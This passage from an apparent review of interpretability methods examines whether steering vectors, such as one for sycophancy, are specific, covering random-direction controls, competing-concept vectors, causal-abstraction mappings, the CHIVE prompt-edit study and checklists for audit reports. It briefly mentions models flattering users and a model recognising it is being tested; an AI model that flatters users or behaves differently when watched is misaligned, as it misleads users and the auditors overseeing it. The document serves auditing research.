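| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25% |

Isotropic directions, unrelated to sycophancy, still averaged 26.5% of the vector's effect. The vector clearly beat them, but that is an easy test to pass. When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 directions, those with a cosine near 0.3 averaged 73% of the vector's effect, and those near 0.7 averaged 91%. A direction can therefore differ a great deal from the vector and have almost the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in two other models, where many geometrically distinct vectors gave equivalent behaviour, so behaviour alone could not show what any of them represented. The evidence fits several candidates, as it does with equally accurate credit models.

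### Why the last comparison is hard to read

The vector's mean effect failed the test against the sign-randomised family. Four of the 320 directions did better, which gives a p-value of (4 + 1)/(320 + 1), or 0.016, and the test required less than 0.01. But all four were close copies of the vector, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so the failure does not show that the vector's effect has little to do with its labels.

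Suppose every pair gave exactly the same difference, d. Whatever the coin tosses, the average would be a multiple of d, usually a small one. Adjusting its strength to the matched divergence would restore its size, and the "random" direction would be the original or its reverse. Real differences vary, and Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the resulting spread of cosines:

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

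where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the vector's direction and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them does not by itself solve the problem. Here A was 0.61 and the actual spread 0.58. Across 21 combinations of data and layer in two related series of Qwen models, the simulated spread ran from 0.44 to 0.92.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats agreement among the pairs' differences as a sign that a single vector represents the behaviour well. But this agreement also raises A and fills the comparison family with copies of the vector.

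The test can still be statistically valid if, without the intended association, either orientation of each pair would have been equally likely. But a failure shows only that the vector did not clearly outperform a family containing many similar directions. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines with the p-value, which requires no further model runs.

An average near zero can hide large effects from individual control directions. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), CAA vectors had a mean effect of 0.124 over 109 settings, while control directions matched by length, matched by divergence on unrelated prompts, or built from shuffled labels all averaged close to zero. This supports steering more than the Qwen result does. But shuffled directions point towards the original about as often as away from it, so their average would be near zero even if many of them had large effects.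 Each comparison also used only 20 directions, too few to estimate the extremes well. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes one run in which a shuffled direction tied with the real one, and bases its claim on other comparisons.

### Weak cases, reversal, transfer and polarity

The vector also failed the test of weakest cases against all three families. It moved the score by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction on seven of the 128 items. Luo and colleagues do not know how often a good vector would fail this test, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence that the vector lacks it.

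Adding the opposite of the vector lowered the score by 3.90, so the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just on general disruption.

Transfer was poor. On 1,024 new items built from a fact-checking dataset, vectors made the same way raised the preference for the right answer in Qwen3-14B but not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite or Gemma 3 27B. The share of right answers did not reliably rise in any of the three models.

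The polarity test checked whether the vector simply makes the model disagree with the user. It used 64 facts, each in one prompt where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. A vector that corrects errors should raise the score in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Two models, each scored in two ways, gave four results. In all four, the score rose when the user was wrong, which is the figure a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three, the score also fell by 0.13 to 0.29 when the user was right, which looks like general opposition to the user. The exception was Qwen scored on complete answer choices, but its accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 79.7% to 78.1%. The other three results resemble a loan applicant raising their score without becoming more likely to repay.

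Three people also rated the models' written replies to the same facts, and their ratings did not match the earlier scores. With the vector, DeepSeek, which had seemed merely contrary, stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen had the better scores, but its rate rose by only 2 points, too little to pass. Nearly all the replies reached the 64-token limit, so longer replies might have given different results.

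### A control that passes

A test that nothing can pass is uninformative, so Luo and colleagues ran a later study with a vector for continuing English text in French. In both Qwen and DeepSeek, this vector beat all three families on mean effect and on the weakest cases. A vector for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

Language is a favourable case because it shows in nearly every word of the output, which makes it easier to recognise than most concepts that auditors care about. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) pushed a small Qwen model from English towards Chinese, and 99.4% of the characters it wrote were Chinese. With a random edit of the same length, 2.7% were.

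The passes are also fragile, since none of the three held when the assumption that each pair's orientation was arbitrary was relaxed slightly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They analysed the cosines after the main result was known, and they found the link between cosine and effect for one behaviour at one layer of one model. They observed the cosines rather than assigning them, and the three families differ in more than alignment. Using different unrelated prompts could also change the matching.

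Specificity may also vary between models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for one task with four other directions of equal length. In Llama, the task vector had an effect of 0.82, while the other directions had effects of at most 0.09. In Qwen, the task vector had an effect of 0.54, while three of the other directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67.

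### A vector for a competing concept

Random directions leave out the likeliest rival explanation, a neighbouring concept. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, used a second vector as the control. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. An evaluator scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. If K and U are the two scores and v_K and v_U the two vectors, specificity is

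½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K)].

Suppose v_K raises K by 0.20 and U by 0.18, while v_U raises K by 0.19 and U by 0.21. Each vector looks successful on its own, but their specificity is only 0.02.

In three models, asking for a framework in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, with a net difference of 0.75 to 1. The vectors moved both scores alike. At every strength in the main experiment, their specificity stayed below 1/12, the smallest gain Xu and Sun had decided to count as useful. At the highest strength, between a twentieth and a third of the matched pairs of vectors produced the same answer word for word.

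The ethical vectors moved together because of how they were made. Unlike a neutral instruction, an instruction to reason as a Kantian both asks for an ethical framework and names one. The request for a framework dominated the two vectors, and the part that distinguished them made up only 5–8% of their squared length. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, did separate. The main experiment used only eight test situations and fairly gentle edits, but 24 further situations gave the same result, and the ethical vectors still moved together at twice their natural strength.

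We can infer that a gender vector should be compared with a vector for a rival concept, such as age or formality, on the same decisions. A second gender vector, built from different texts, separately tests whether the result depends on the texts used to build the first.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A steering vector is a simple edit. Researchers who want to show that a network carries out a whole algorithm often use more flexible ones, which swap learned coordinates between inputs as DAS does. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, they say that the network implements it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the mapping from activations to coordinates can take any reversible form. Some mapping then aligns any algorithm for a task with any network, given five conditions:

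1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the mapping can act as a lookup table, so it may perform the whole algorithm itself. Each input produces a distinct activation, and the mapping can assign that activation whatever value the algorithm would have computed. It can also send each swapped combination to an activation that produces the required answer.

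Sutter, Minder and colleagues also ran experiments without the theorem's last condition. On the task of naming who receives a gift, they perfectly aligned an algorithm with language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task. The mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from training.

That failure is central to the replies. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the mapping gives real control over its outputs. They deny that this makes a good explanation, because we usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, and a contrived mapping offers little help with that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also stress generalisation, and note that their proof does not show whether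 anyone could learn the mapping from limited data.

Another reply, allowing only linear mappings, blocks this theorem but does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* proves that a reversible linear map can join two unrelated directions if the inputs form tight, well-separated groups along one direction and moving along the other reliably changes the output. A stricter version covers rotations, the maps DAS normally uses. Generalisation is therefore a more useful requirement for an auditor, meaning that an edit fitted to some applications should predict what happens with others.

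### Checks against changed prompts

The most direct test of such a prediction is to change the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this in a system called CHIVE, developed in Anthropic's fellows programme. It has four steps:

1. A target model answers each of tens of thousands of prompts 30 times.
2. An investigator model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
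3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. An independent judge rates how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

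Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test three tools that read activations. One answers questions about an activation, another describes it in words, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, lists its active features. A predictor model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given a conversation and a proposed prompt edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the behaviour's measured rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by at most 15. Some predictors could also query one of the tools up to five times.

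No tool led to better predictions than reading the conversation did. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings, but this did not help. The tools changed some predictions, making some better and others worse. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how the two were connected. In the outputs of the tool that describes activations in words, a judge found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

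The study excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Its negative result is therefore not direct evidence about edited activations. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and anyone could have checked them by editing the prompt, whereas auditors most need internal tools when no clean edit exists. Karvonen and colleagues still conclude on Anthropic's blog that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive, and that system cards should distinguish between what auditors learned from a tool and what was already visible in the transcript.

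By inference, the same standard of proof carries over to audits of language models. An auditor who thinks that a vector works through gender can predict how changing a name will affect a rating, then change the name and check. The auditor can also rename the answers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports that unedited models followed remapped answer labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. Part of that effect was tied to a particular word. A vector that raises the rate of "bad" credit ratings might likewise promote the word "bad" rather than an unfavourable judgement.

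### What an audit report should state

These studies suggest five things that a report should state when it uses an edited activation to support a claim about a model's ordinary behaviour, though no single study proposes all five.

1. **Size of the edit.** The report should give the length of the edit relative to the activation's own length, and its KL divergence on unrelated prompts. It should also say how the auditor chose the strength, since choosing the one with the largest effect inflates the result.
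2. **Distance from natural activations.** This needs a baseline, such as the distance between two sets of unedited activations, and a description of the prompts behind it. A prompt sample that omits rare states will make them look unnatural.
3. **Comparison directions.** The report should show the effects of all of them, not only their average, with their cosines to the vector. Random directions and directions built from the same texts answer different questions.
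4. **A second vector.** One should represent the same concept but come from other texts, and another should represent a competing concept. If the competitor has the same effect, the report should name what the two share.
5. **Agreement with changed inputs.** The auditor should write down beforehand which change to the prompt ought to have the same effect, and how large it should be. If no such change is available, as when an auditor suppresses a model's recognition of a test, the report should say that this check is missing and present the result as a hypothesis.
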